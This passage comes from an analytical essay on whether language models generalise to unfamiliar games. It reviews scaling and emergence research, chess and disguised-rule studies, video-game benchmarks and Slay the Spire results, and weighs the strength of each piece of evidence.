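Later work found that some jumps remain under finer measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions at intermediate points in their training. Scores improved suddenly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when they were based on the probability of the correct answer instead of the number of correct answers.

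Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) combine parts of both explanations in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not, even under a continuous measure of error. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. A company that trains only one model at each size would see a sudden jump when one happened to fall into the successful group. By the same reasoning, a flat score from a single training run could partly be bad luck.

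### Can anyone predict the jump?

Task scores often don't follow a predictable curve as models scale, which weakens the case for expecting a game score to rise with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and fell, showed no trend or were too noisy to read. Changing details of the test, such as the number of answer choices, could change the pattern. These were mostly short language tasks, so the 39% can't be applied to games, but the results do mean that a flat score can't generally be assumed to rise later. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

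*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer closely followed compute for about 90% of questions. When the score also took the wrong options into account, that figure fell to about 40%. A larger model may give the right answer more probability than a smaller model does, but still favour a tempting wrong one. The same could happen in a game, where a model could get better at predicting good moves without getting better at choosing them, because it has to prefer the best move to every attractive bad one.

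### When the scaling explanation can be tested

The claim that an ability will emerge later is compatible with any flat score, because if the next model also fails, a defender of the claim can say that the threshold is higher still. No result can count against the claim unless the defender commits to a scale, a date or a finer measure that should already be improving.

A flat score can't be used to predict when scores will start to rise. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model a test score as an S-shaped function of a model's capability minus the test's difficulty. They note that OpenAI's first GPT and its much more capable successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. When all the models are on the flat part of the curve, many different estimates of the test's difficulty fit the data about equally well. One could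 estimate a model's capability from other tests, but the method assumes that a single number describes capability, and people who see a limit on generalisation reject that assumption, at least for games.

Measuring individual decisions does allow a prediction. Suppose a model makes the wrong decision 10% of the time in the strict 100-decision game, and each new release cuts this error rate by 30%. The first three models win 0.003%, 0.07% and 0.7% of their games, rates that few testers could distinguish from zero. The next four win about 3%, 9%, 18% and 31%. Someone who had measured the error rates of the first three could have forecast these wins. If the error rate had instead stopped falling at 5%, testers could have seen that the forecast was wrong without waiting for wins.

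Games offer several finer measures, the simplest of which is how often a model makes a legal move. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gave models lists of the legal moves and counted a game as lost after ten illegal attempts in a row. It also recorded illegal moves as a share of all turns, which revealed differences between models that wins and losses did not. Because a model can learn how the pieces move and still play badly, *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) tracked legal moves separately from moves that gave check or checkmate.

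In games with levels, testers can count how many a model completes. Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* has at least six levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones, so progress beyond the first few is informative. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial that random play sometimes solves, so completing it means little. In a fighting game or a card game such as Slay the Spire, testers can record how much damage the model takes per round. This measure can also be misleading, because a model may take less damage by playing so cautiously that it never wins.

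If several such measures improve from one release to the next while wins stay at zero, the scaling explanation gains support. If they are also flat, and the tests are large enough to detect a change, anyone defending that explanation has to say why even the more detailed measures show no progress. A jump like those in the addition experiment would still be possible, but there would be no sign that one is coming. Researchers can also look for a hidden ability by briefly fine-tuning a model on the task.

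### Scaling and the weak claim can both be true

Scaling contradicts the strong claim of a limit on generalisation but not the weak one, though people often present it as the alternative to any such limit. Companies that scale up their models usually scale up the training data as well. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a performance penalty. The larger data set contains more games, puzzles and discussions of both, so it may include close relatives of a task that was unlike anything in the smaller one.

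A model's score can then rise with scale even if the model generalises no further from its examples than before. Zhao and colleagues showed that adding relevant data can affect scores in much the same way as adding parameters. They reset part of a model with 0.5 billion parameters and retrained it on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 80 retrained copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, some succeeded and some failed. With more than 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level reliably with only 10%. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether the developers had added parameters or relevant examples.

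Comparisons between large models show the same thing less clearly. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this, but nobody had tested these separately.

When a larger model starts winning an unfamiliar game, this counts against the weak claim only if the added training data contained nothing more similar to the game than the smaller model's data did.

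## Comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar games

If the weak claim is right, a model should do worse on unfamiliar material than on familiar material of the same difficulty. A low score at an unfamiliar game alone can't show this, because the model may play familiar games just as badly. Zork is one of the best-known text adventures, yet the chatbots in *Playing With AI* completed only about 10% of it on average, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20%. Similar scores at a new game could easily be attributed to its novelty.

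A better test gives the same models both kinds of material and keeps everything else equal. The second part is hard to do.

### Chess positions at three distances from known play

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares familiar and unfamiliar chess positions. Chess is familiar to every model, so the unfamiliar positions are out-of-distribution only in how the pieces are arranged.

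The comparison uses three sets of 500 chess positions. The first contains opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. The second contains positions reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position, excluding any found in the database. These still look somewhat like ordinary chess. The third contains positions with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed on random squares. Many of these would be very unlikely or impossible in a real game.

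Each model received a position as a line of text in a standard notation and had to name the best move and give a short reason. Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, then estimated how much the move had weakened the model's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped this loss at 1,000 and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss per move, so lower is better. Most of the figures for OpenAI's models were calculated from averages and percentage changes in the paper.

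| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025), minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), extended thinking off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

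Every model did worse the further the positions were from known play. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost about half a pawn per move in the openings and more than eight pawns per move in the scattered positions. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, lost about half a pawn per move even on the set of positions where it did worst.

However, the scattered positions may be harder. In an opening, few legal moves lose much. When pieces stand on random squares, many of them are under attack, and a careless move can lose a queen. Pleiss and colleagues partly corrected for this difficulty. They left out illegal moves, measured how much each model's moves worsened its position on average, and divided that by the same average for a program that picks legal moves at random. Even then, OpenAI's models with little or no reasoning were no better than the random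 program in the scattered positions. The researchers accept that this correction does not fully separate novelty from difficulty.

### Illegal moves

Pleiss and colleagues therefore consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. A bishop moves diagonally in every position, and checking a move against the rules takes a few definite steps. A player who has learned the rules should have little reason to break them more often in an unusual position, but one who has only learned which moves tend to occur in which positions would do so much more often.

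The models broke the rules much more often in the scattered positions than in the openings. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8.2% of the positions reached by random moves and 51.6% of the scattered positions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all broke the rules in at least 70% of the scattered positions.

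This is good evidence that the models did not apply the rules reliably, but novelty may not be the only cause. The same rules can be harder to apply in some positions than in others. For example, scattering the pieces can put the player to move in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. In one such position from the paper, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning both proposed moves that left the king in check.

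A model that misreads the line of text describing the board will also make illegal moves, even if it knows the rules. Models probably read descriptions of common openings more accurately because they have seen them so often. The pattern held when the models wrote their moves in a different notation, but the researchers did not try presenting the board differently. Some of the illegal moves could therefore be due to how the board was presented rather than a limit on the models' ability.

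Claude's 72.0% is also partly a result of the test set-up. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and it reached the limit in 200 of the 500 scattered positions because it began reasoning in prose instead of giving the short answer that the prompt required. It still broke the rules in 54.3% of the positions where it finished its answer. The positions where it was cut off were not a random sample, so neither figure shows how often it would have broken the rules with a higher limit.

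### What reasoning changed

The chess results look quite different depending on whether we compare generations of models or amounts of reasoning. In known openings, the average loss from the models' moves fell by about 70% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by about 70% again from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In the scattered positions, it fell by only 9% and then 6%. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that each new generation has brought a smaller gain in generalisation.

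But moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's losses in the scattered positions by 65%, far more than both changes of generation had. The slow progress was therefore found in models that answer almost immediately, and it is little evidence about models that reason first, which is how people would normally use them on a hard problem. Even with moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move in the scattered positions, which would usually decide a game between strong players.

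The researchers interpret the reasoning results less favourably. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a known opening and 17,000 on a scattered position. The percentage improvement was 22.5% per thousand tokens in the openings but only 3.8% in the scattered positions. The researchers infer that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

That conclusion goes too far. The measure penalises any player who sensibly spends longer on harder problems. The total improvement was also largest in the middle set, at 85%, although none of those positions were in the database. A simpler reading is that reasoning helped a great deal with unfamiliar positions but not enough to make up for their unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

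The study's main weakness is that it is observational. The researchers could not see what the models had trained on, and they could not change how familiar a position was without changing other things about it. The scattered positions have different numbers of pieces from the openings, fewer normal pawn structures and more immediate tactics. No people attempted the same positions. The researchers propose a better version using rare but reachable positions, matched with one another for material and number of legal moves.

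### Formal rules with the names disguised

One way to hold difficulty constant is to change only the words used to describe a game. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) did this in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, using the description language for general game-playing programs. In this language, every rule is a logical statement. For instance, one rule of noughts and crosses states that a symbol has completed a column if it is in all three of the column's cells. Replacing the word "column" throughout with a meaningless string would not change the behaviour of a program that follows the rules.

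The researchers chose 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to work out what the rules implied, but did not have to play well. Depending on the task, they had to give the state of the game after one move, list every legal move, or follow five moves from the start and give the final state. In the hardest task, they also had to choose the five moves themselves.

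In the disguised versions, the researchers replaced the names with random strings of characters, numbered terms such as "term1" and "term2", or unrelated everyday words such as "chair" and "forest". The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right, averaged over the 35 games.

| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
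| All legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Five moves of the model's own and the final state | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |
| State after five given moves, original names | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| The same, random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| The same, numbered terms | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| The same, everyday words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

A disguised game has the same rules, states and number of logical steps as the original, so any difference in score must come from the names. A model can recall how a rook moves from the word "rook" before it has worked through the rule, which it can't do from a random string. Scattering chess pieces, by contrast, changes the problem as well as how familiar it is.

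Świechowski and colleagues describe the fall in scores as mild, and conclude that the models did not need to have seen similar game descriptions to succeed. "Mild" is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got 64.3% of the final states exactly right with random strings, but not for GPT-OSS 120B, whose score fell by about four fifths. The models varied greatly in how much they depended on familiar names, and the strongest model depended on them least.

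The new names can also make the task harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, so the fall in scores probably overstates how much the models had relied on familiarity. Everyday words gave the lowest exact scores for all four models, and the researchers suspect that the words' ordinary meanings made the rules harder to follow. Numbered terms look alike and are easy to mix up. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers overlapped slightly more with the correct ones when the game used random strings than when it used the original names (0.90 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1), although fewer of them were perfect.

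However, disguising a well-known game does not make it entirely unfamiliar. A model might recognise chess from the size of the board and the way the pieces move, even if the pieces have been renamed. The small fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance is therefore good evidence that it could follow rules without familiar words to help it, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a game unlike any it had seen.

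The models also made mistakes by following prior expectations instead of the written rules. In a trading game called farmers, the rule writers had apparently left out two rules, under which a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind already held. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. During the tests, however, the models produced states that followed the missing rules rather than the rules they were given.

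For the two Gemini models, the gap between original and disguised games grew with the number of moves. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 percentage points lower than on the original games after one move and 18 points lower after ten. The researchers suggest that without meaningful names, models struggle to keep track of what each symbol stands for. A slightly higher chance of error at each move would be enough to make the gap grow.

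Results for individual games need more caution. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 30% of the five-move states right, while the generally weaker Flash got all of them. The researchers at one point attribute this to complex interactions in the game, but they also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly wrote its answers in the wrong format, despite identifying the relevant facts. Its average overlap with the correct states was also exactly 0.30, as we would expect if 30% of its answers were perfect and the rest received zero because the checker could not read them. Its low score in this game therefore probably reflects formatting errors more than poor reasoning.

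The study's largest limit is that it tested how well models simulate games, not how well they play them. A model that can work out what each move leads to could in principle look ahead and choose a good move. Świechowski and colleagues want to test more models, and to use families of games in which they can adjust one source of complexity at a time.

### Three classic games and three invented ones

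In 2025, a blogger organised a small tournament in which language models played to win. It paired three classic games with three new ones of roughly similar complexity. Chess was paired with Fantastical Chess, Go on a small board with Shove, and Connect 4 with Hugs and Kisses. The six players were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a program that moved at random, and a team of the blogger's friends and family. Every player met every other player once at each game, for a total of 90 matches. A win was worth one point and a draw half a point, so each player could earn up to 15 points on the classic games and 15 on the new ones.

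| Player | Classic games | Invented games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.5 | 2 |
| People | 14 | 9.5 |
| Random moves | 3 | 5 |

The organiser had predicted that the models would do worse at the invented games, because they might have memorised strategies for the classic ones. But GPT-5 did about equally well at both, and GPT-4.1 did better at the invented games. The organiser attributed this to even GPT-5 not having remembered enough about chess to play it well. In one match, it spent hours trying to force checkmate with a queen and a knight, and eventually won by promoting a pawn instead.

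Luck alone could explain most of these differences. A player with an even chance of winning each match would win between 4 and 11 of 15 matches about 96% of the time, and both of GPT-4.1's scores are within that range. Each pair of players also met only once at each game, so a single blunder could reverse a result. A sample this small can reveal a very large gap, such as a model that wins nearly all its familiar games and loses nearly all its unfamiliar ones. GPT-5 showed no such gap, but the tournament could easily have missed a moderate one.

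The scores are also relative, so if unfamiliarity made all four models play worse by the same amount, their results against one another would hardly change. Only the matches against the people and the random program could reveal the decline, and there were few of those. The people were not a fixed standard either, because they were beginners at all six games and the invented ones were as new to them as to the models.

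A game's complexity seemed to matter more than its novelty. On the two simplest games, Connect 4 and Hugs and Kisses, GPT-5 scored 10 points and the people scored 5. On chess and Fantastical Chess, the people scored 9.5 and GPT-5 scored 8. The organiser takes this as a sign that language models have improved at shallow calculation but not at discovering new strategies. Each player had only 10 matches in each group, so these results are at most a reason to run a larger test.

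### The video games behind Togelius's verdict

Julian Togelius predicts that a language model will almost certainly fail at a new video game. NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him after he updated an older game benchmark for language models: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." The results from that benchmark are more mixed. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-wrote and which now includes later models, adapts 118 simple two-dimensional video games to text. At every step, the model receives the rules in English, a map of letters and symbols, its position and the available actions, and then chooses one action. In the standard set-up, it has no record of what it did before.

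The broadest test used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It played each of 540 levels twice, won 10.27% of its attempts and never won at 477 of the levels. The researchers also compared nine models on six of the games, with each model playing five levels five times. The table shows win rates in per cent for seven of these models and for olets, a search program that had won an international competition in general video-game playing.

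| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
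| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| olets | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |

"All of them" is fair for the first three models in the table and for Llama 3.2 90B, which won nothing, but it is wrong for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash had the same average as olets, even though olets could use the game's own software to simulate future moves and Gemini 3 Flash could not. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier model from the same company, averaged 3%.

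Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benchmark reveals fundamental weaknesses in frontier models. Their best evidence is Boulderdash, where the player digs through a large level while avoiding falling boulders and fast enemies. No language model ever won it, while olets won 56% of the time. They also describe models that misjudged distances on the map or kept walking into a wall between them and a key. On average, models bumped into walls 137 times in a row in games they lost and 14 times in games they won.

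The lack of memory may have contributed, since a model that can't see its last move can easily repeat it. When the researchers gave six of the models a record of recent play, some scores rose and others fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They couldn't afford to include Gemini 3 Flash and the DeepSeek models in this test, so we don't know whether memory would have helped the newest models in the study.

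These results don't show whether models fail at new games, because most of the games are not very new. Many of the 118 are modelled on existing arcade or independent titles, and some have famous names, such as Zelda and Sokoban. Gemini 3 Flash's high scores are therefore weak evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar games, and the older models' low scores are not evidence that they are especially weak at such games.

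Results from one pair of games suggest that difficulty can matter more than familiarity. Sokoban and RealSokoban have the same rules, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program generated the Sokoban levels, while the RealSokoban levels come from an established collection by human designers and usually require longer plans. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of the time on the generated levels and 4% on the human-designed ones, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity mattered more.

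Evidence from other video games gives some reason to doubt that failure at unfamiliar games is almost certain. Popular Science mentions SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that combines an earlier game-playing model with the reasoning of the company's Gemini model. Google DeepMind describes it as a significant step towards playing three-dimensional games as people do, including games it had not specifically trained on. But without matched scores on familiar and unfamiliar games, we can't tell how much worse SIMA 2 plays when a game is new.

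### What a gap can and cannot show

The chess and disguised-rules studies show that the models tested performed better on familiar material, but not that the cause was the same in both. In the chess study, the cause could be a lack of similar examples, harder tactics or trouble reading the board. In the disguised games, changing the names made performance worse, but it could have done so by removing useful knowledge, introducing confusion or both.

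Comparisons between whole games can also mislead because testers may have spent years improving the harness for a well-known game. NYU Tandon reports that when language models succeed at familiar games, they often depend on elaborate software built for that game, and do much worse without it. If a tester gives the same model a new game with only a general-purpose harness, the gap in performance will partly reflect the testers' preparation. A fair comparison needs harnesses of similar quality for both games.

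People also play better at games they know well, so a gap between familiar and unfamiliar games doesn't distinguish language models from people unless people attempt the same tasks. The weak claim would be more convincing if models' performance dropped much more than people's on unfamiliar tasks, but none of these studies measured that reliably.

We also can't tell from one gap whether it will last, and it can seem to grow or shrink depending on whether we measure it as a difference or a ratio. When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, the difference between its average errors in scattered positions and known openings shrank from about 795 to 287. The ratio between them grew from about 16 to 25, because its errors in the openings had almost disappeared. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the ratio and find a widening gap. But the average error in scattered positions is a better guide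 to how badly the model would play an unfamiliar position, and it fell by nearly two thirds.

The newest model in any of these comparisons is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and the researchers tested it with extended thinking off. None of the comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the gaps may have since narrowed or closed.

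## Progress across model releases in games and other fields

Language models became much better at several games during 2026. How much this counts against a limit on generalisation depends on whether they also improved in other fields over the same period, and whether companies had trained them for those games.

### Slay the Spire

In Slay the Spire, the player fights turn-based battles with a deck of cards, can add a card after most of them, and faces a boss at the end of each of three acts. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a program that plays the sequel, explains why such a game is hard for machines. A run, meaning one attempt at the whole game, takes several hundred decisions, and luck matters so much that a single win or loss is weak evidence of how well the player chose. A deck that does well early is often wrong for the final bosses. The last act's boss accounted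 for 7% of one program's decisions but 59% of its losses. Testers who measure how far a model gets, which is finer than counting wins, could therefore give it credit for choosing cards that later make it lose the run.

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched SpireClimb, a test in which models play Slay the Spire by looking at the screen and clicking. Chen (2026) reported at the time, in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, that leading models could barely beat the game only months earlier. Mantell and Stewart say the improvement took six months. By the end of that period, the best models won over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra won 17%, while the other models tested won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs at that setting.

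The scaling explanation predicts roughly this pattern. As models improve, their scores at an easy setting approach the maximum before their scores at a hard one rise above zero. But we would also see this pattern if OpenAI had trained its models on the game.

Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in March 2026. That is a higher share than it won in the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top players win about 95% of runs on it. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the original didn't come solely from prior knowledge. That modest conclusion is fair, but Astra may still have been familiar with the sequel, which shares a lot with the first game. The developer reported selling 3 million copies in the first week, so players had probably written a lot about the sequel by the time Astra came out.

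### A model older than the game it played

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a cleaner test because it came out in February 2026, a month before Slay the Spire 2, so it can't have learned from guides to the finished game in pretraining. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes AgenticSTS, a harness that gives a model an organised memory instead of a growing record of the conversation. At the lowest difficulty, Gemini won 3 of 10 games without a store of strategic skills and 6 of 10 with one.

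Those wins are some evidence against the strong claim, since the model beat a game that didn't exist when its developers trained it. The evidence is limited, because the setting was the easiest, the game was a sequel, and the harness supplied extensive knowledge about it, as Chen and colleagues point out.

We can't conclude that the skills memory helped. If it made no difference, luck would still produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the researchers would have needed about 42 games in each condition. Samples are small partly because games like this are slow and expensive to run. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), a game took Astra a median of 2.2 hours at its maximum reasoning setting, and the cost led the researchers to replace a planned 25 games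 with a test that could stop early.

There is better evidence that the harness as a whole mattered. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played five games with each of two publicly available harnesses that keep a growing transcript, and won none. Pooled, that is 0 of 10 against 6 of 10, a difference that luck would produce only about 1% of the time. The harnesses differed in many ways, so we don't know which difference mattered. But someone who had tested Gemini with only one of these two could have reported that it was unable to beat the sequel.

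The memory also worked less well for other models. The researchers gave two of them an unchanged copy of what Gemini had stored during its own games. The Decoder reports that Qwen 3.6-27B's average score rose by 84.5%, DeepSeek V4-Pro's fell by 18.1%, and neither model won a game. Using the same harness for each release therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a harness that suits one model may make another perform worse.

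### What forecasters expected

In mid-2025, users of the prediction market Manifold gave a 25% chance that an AI would be able to beat the sequel at its lowest difficulty when the game came out (*Will an AI be able to beat ascension 0*). The person who posed the question wanted a method that would work within a few days of release. A commenter explained the low odds by saying that the better programs for the first game relied on brute-force search, which would be largely infeasible so soon after a release, and that every attempt with a language model had been "terrible".

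Astra's results came months after the release, so they don't settle that question, but they do count against the low opinion of language models behind it. On the version of the sequel that Astra played, the best published programs built for the game that chose moves without searching ahead won 8% of runs at the hardest setting, averaged over five characters. Spire Mentor, a program that does search ahead, won 14% in its developer's own test on a different version, and 8.8% when other researchers ran it. For a while, a general language model was ahead of several programs built specially for the game.

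Astra probably also did better than ordinary players. Players of all skill levels won between 11% and 20% of the runs at this difficulty that they uploaded to a community site. They were playing later versions of the game, though, and people who upload their runs may not be typical.

### Writing the game and playing it

In March 2026, language models were clearly better at programming than at playing games. A researcher at METR (2026), looking for tasks hard enough to show the limits of what AI agents could do, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate Slay the Spire and another card game, Balatro, as text programs. With a simple harness, it produced versions that were mostly playable but somewhat broken. Around the same time, the best models were still struggling to win the real Slay the Spire at its easiest setting.

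The contrast supports the premise that, at least that spring, programming had improved and games had not. But different standards of success exaggerate the contrast, because a somewhat broken program counts as a partial success while a run that ends at the last boss counts as a loss. The researcher later added that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination, so first impressions can overstate a model's ability in a way that a win rate doesn't.

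Astra won at NetHack with a harness it built itself, which suggests that progress in programming can also raise game scores directly. In January, Kenny had believed that a language model would win only if someone carefully built the right harness by hand, but Kenny didn't write or even read the code Astra used. A company could improve a model's play in this way by training it to write software, without training it on any game.

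### Other games

Models also improved at less famous games. Claude Opus 5 solved derekjames's private text adventure. Since Astra came out, Epoch AI has seen average play better than the median person's on the obscure board game in EBR-bench.

Results in chess are more mixed. Pleiss and colleagues found that successive models that answered almost immediately improved much more in well-known openings than in positions with scattered pieces. A chess rating based on ordinary games would mostly reflect familiar positions, so it could rise for years while play in unfamiliar ones hardly changed.

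*Starburst* may be an exception to the general rise. The leading models of late 2024 couldn't solve even the easiest stage of this private game, and its maker describes it as unsaturated since summer 2024. Scores may still have risen, though, because "unsaturated" only means that models have not reached the top of the scale.

How testers choose games also affects these records. Epoch AI says it wants games at which AI systems start out weak but face no obvious barrier to improving. That is sensible for a test of learning, but it makes the chosen games an unfair sample. Models will score low on them at first even if they play many other games well, and those scores will have plenty of room to rise.

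### Do all fields rise together?

To find out whether fields improve together, researchers can make a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. If the models that do well in one column usually do well in the others, one number per model can summarise most of the grid. Statisticians call this number a common factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is based on this idea and uses the method of Ho and colleagues, in which a model's expected score is:

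score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. An algorithm finds the values that best fit all the known scores together.

We can then check whether a model plays a game better or worse than its index predicts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a game has a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.3. A model with an index of 155 should win 18% of its games, and one with an index of 165 should win 82%. If the second model wins only 40%, it is playing like a model with an index of about 159, so it is roughly six points behind at this game.

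A good fit doesn't show that models are improving as fast at a game as they are at mathematics, because researchers estimate D and a from scores as well. If every model were six points behind at a game, the algorithm would rate the game as six points harder. If models fell steadily further behind, a lower steepness could still make the game appear to fit.

The distance is more useful for finding a model whose results don't fit the pattern of the others. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had an index of 169. If two such models had very different win rates at one game, general ability as measured by the index couldn't explain the difference. Testers could then check whether one model had targeted training, read the screen more accurately or had a harness that suited it better.

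A strong common factor would also be weaker evidence of general ability than it seems. If a company trains each new model more on mathematics and, separately, more on code, both scores will rise with every release and correlate closely, even if training in one field doesn't improve scores in the other. A better test would compare models from about the same time, or check whether releases with unusually large gains in one field also had them in another.

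Such comparisons show that models don't progress equally even in mathematics and programming. When Astra came out, it led the general index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If results can diverge like this in the two fields that companies are thought to train for most, it isn't surprising when a game lags behind both. The lag would have to be large and lasting to suggest a limit on generalisation.

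### Which field improved faster?

Models improved at cybersecurity, which is close to programming, over roughly the same months as they did at Slay the Spire. On the cybersecurity version of the index, GPT-5.4 from March scored 157, while Astra and Opus 5.5 scored 171 in October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. He concludes that there is no good answer to questions such as whether a gain of 14 points is larger or smaller than a rise from near failure to 98% at a card game. In SpireClimb, for example, the same models' progress over the same six months looks enormous at the easiest setting and modest at the hardest.

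The index doesn't remove this difficulty. Epoch AI calls the work behind it an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together, and a model's score can change after release. Astra's score went from 166 at its release to 169 by late October, and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166. Differences of two or three points between scores published at different times may therefore not reflect any difference in ability.

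Lewis's objection affects claims about how fast models improved more than claims about how they rank. We can still say that a later model beat an earlier one at a game, or that the models with the highest indices also won the most runs. But the argument for a limit often relies on the claim that models improved much faster at mathematics than at games. That claim is only safe when a game score barely moved, which stopped being true of Slay the Spire in 2026.

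A high index can also overstate a model's ability outside games. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of employees. In an earlier round of 11 tasks, the leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at open-ended work such as designing informative experiments. This may be because open-ended tasks are harder, or because companies find it easier to train models on tasks whose results they can check.

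### The investment explanation

According to the investment explanation, models are good at what companies have had reason to train them for. Companies have strong reasons to train models on code because a program can check the results and customers pay for them. A program can also check who won most games, but few businesses need a model that plays card games. If companies neglected games, the likelier cause was therefore a lack of customers rather than a lack of reliable rewards.

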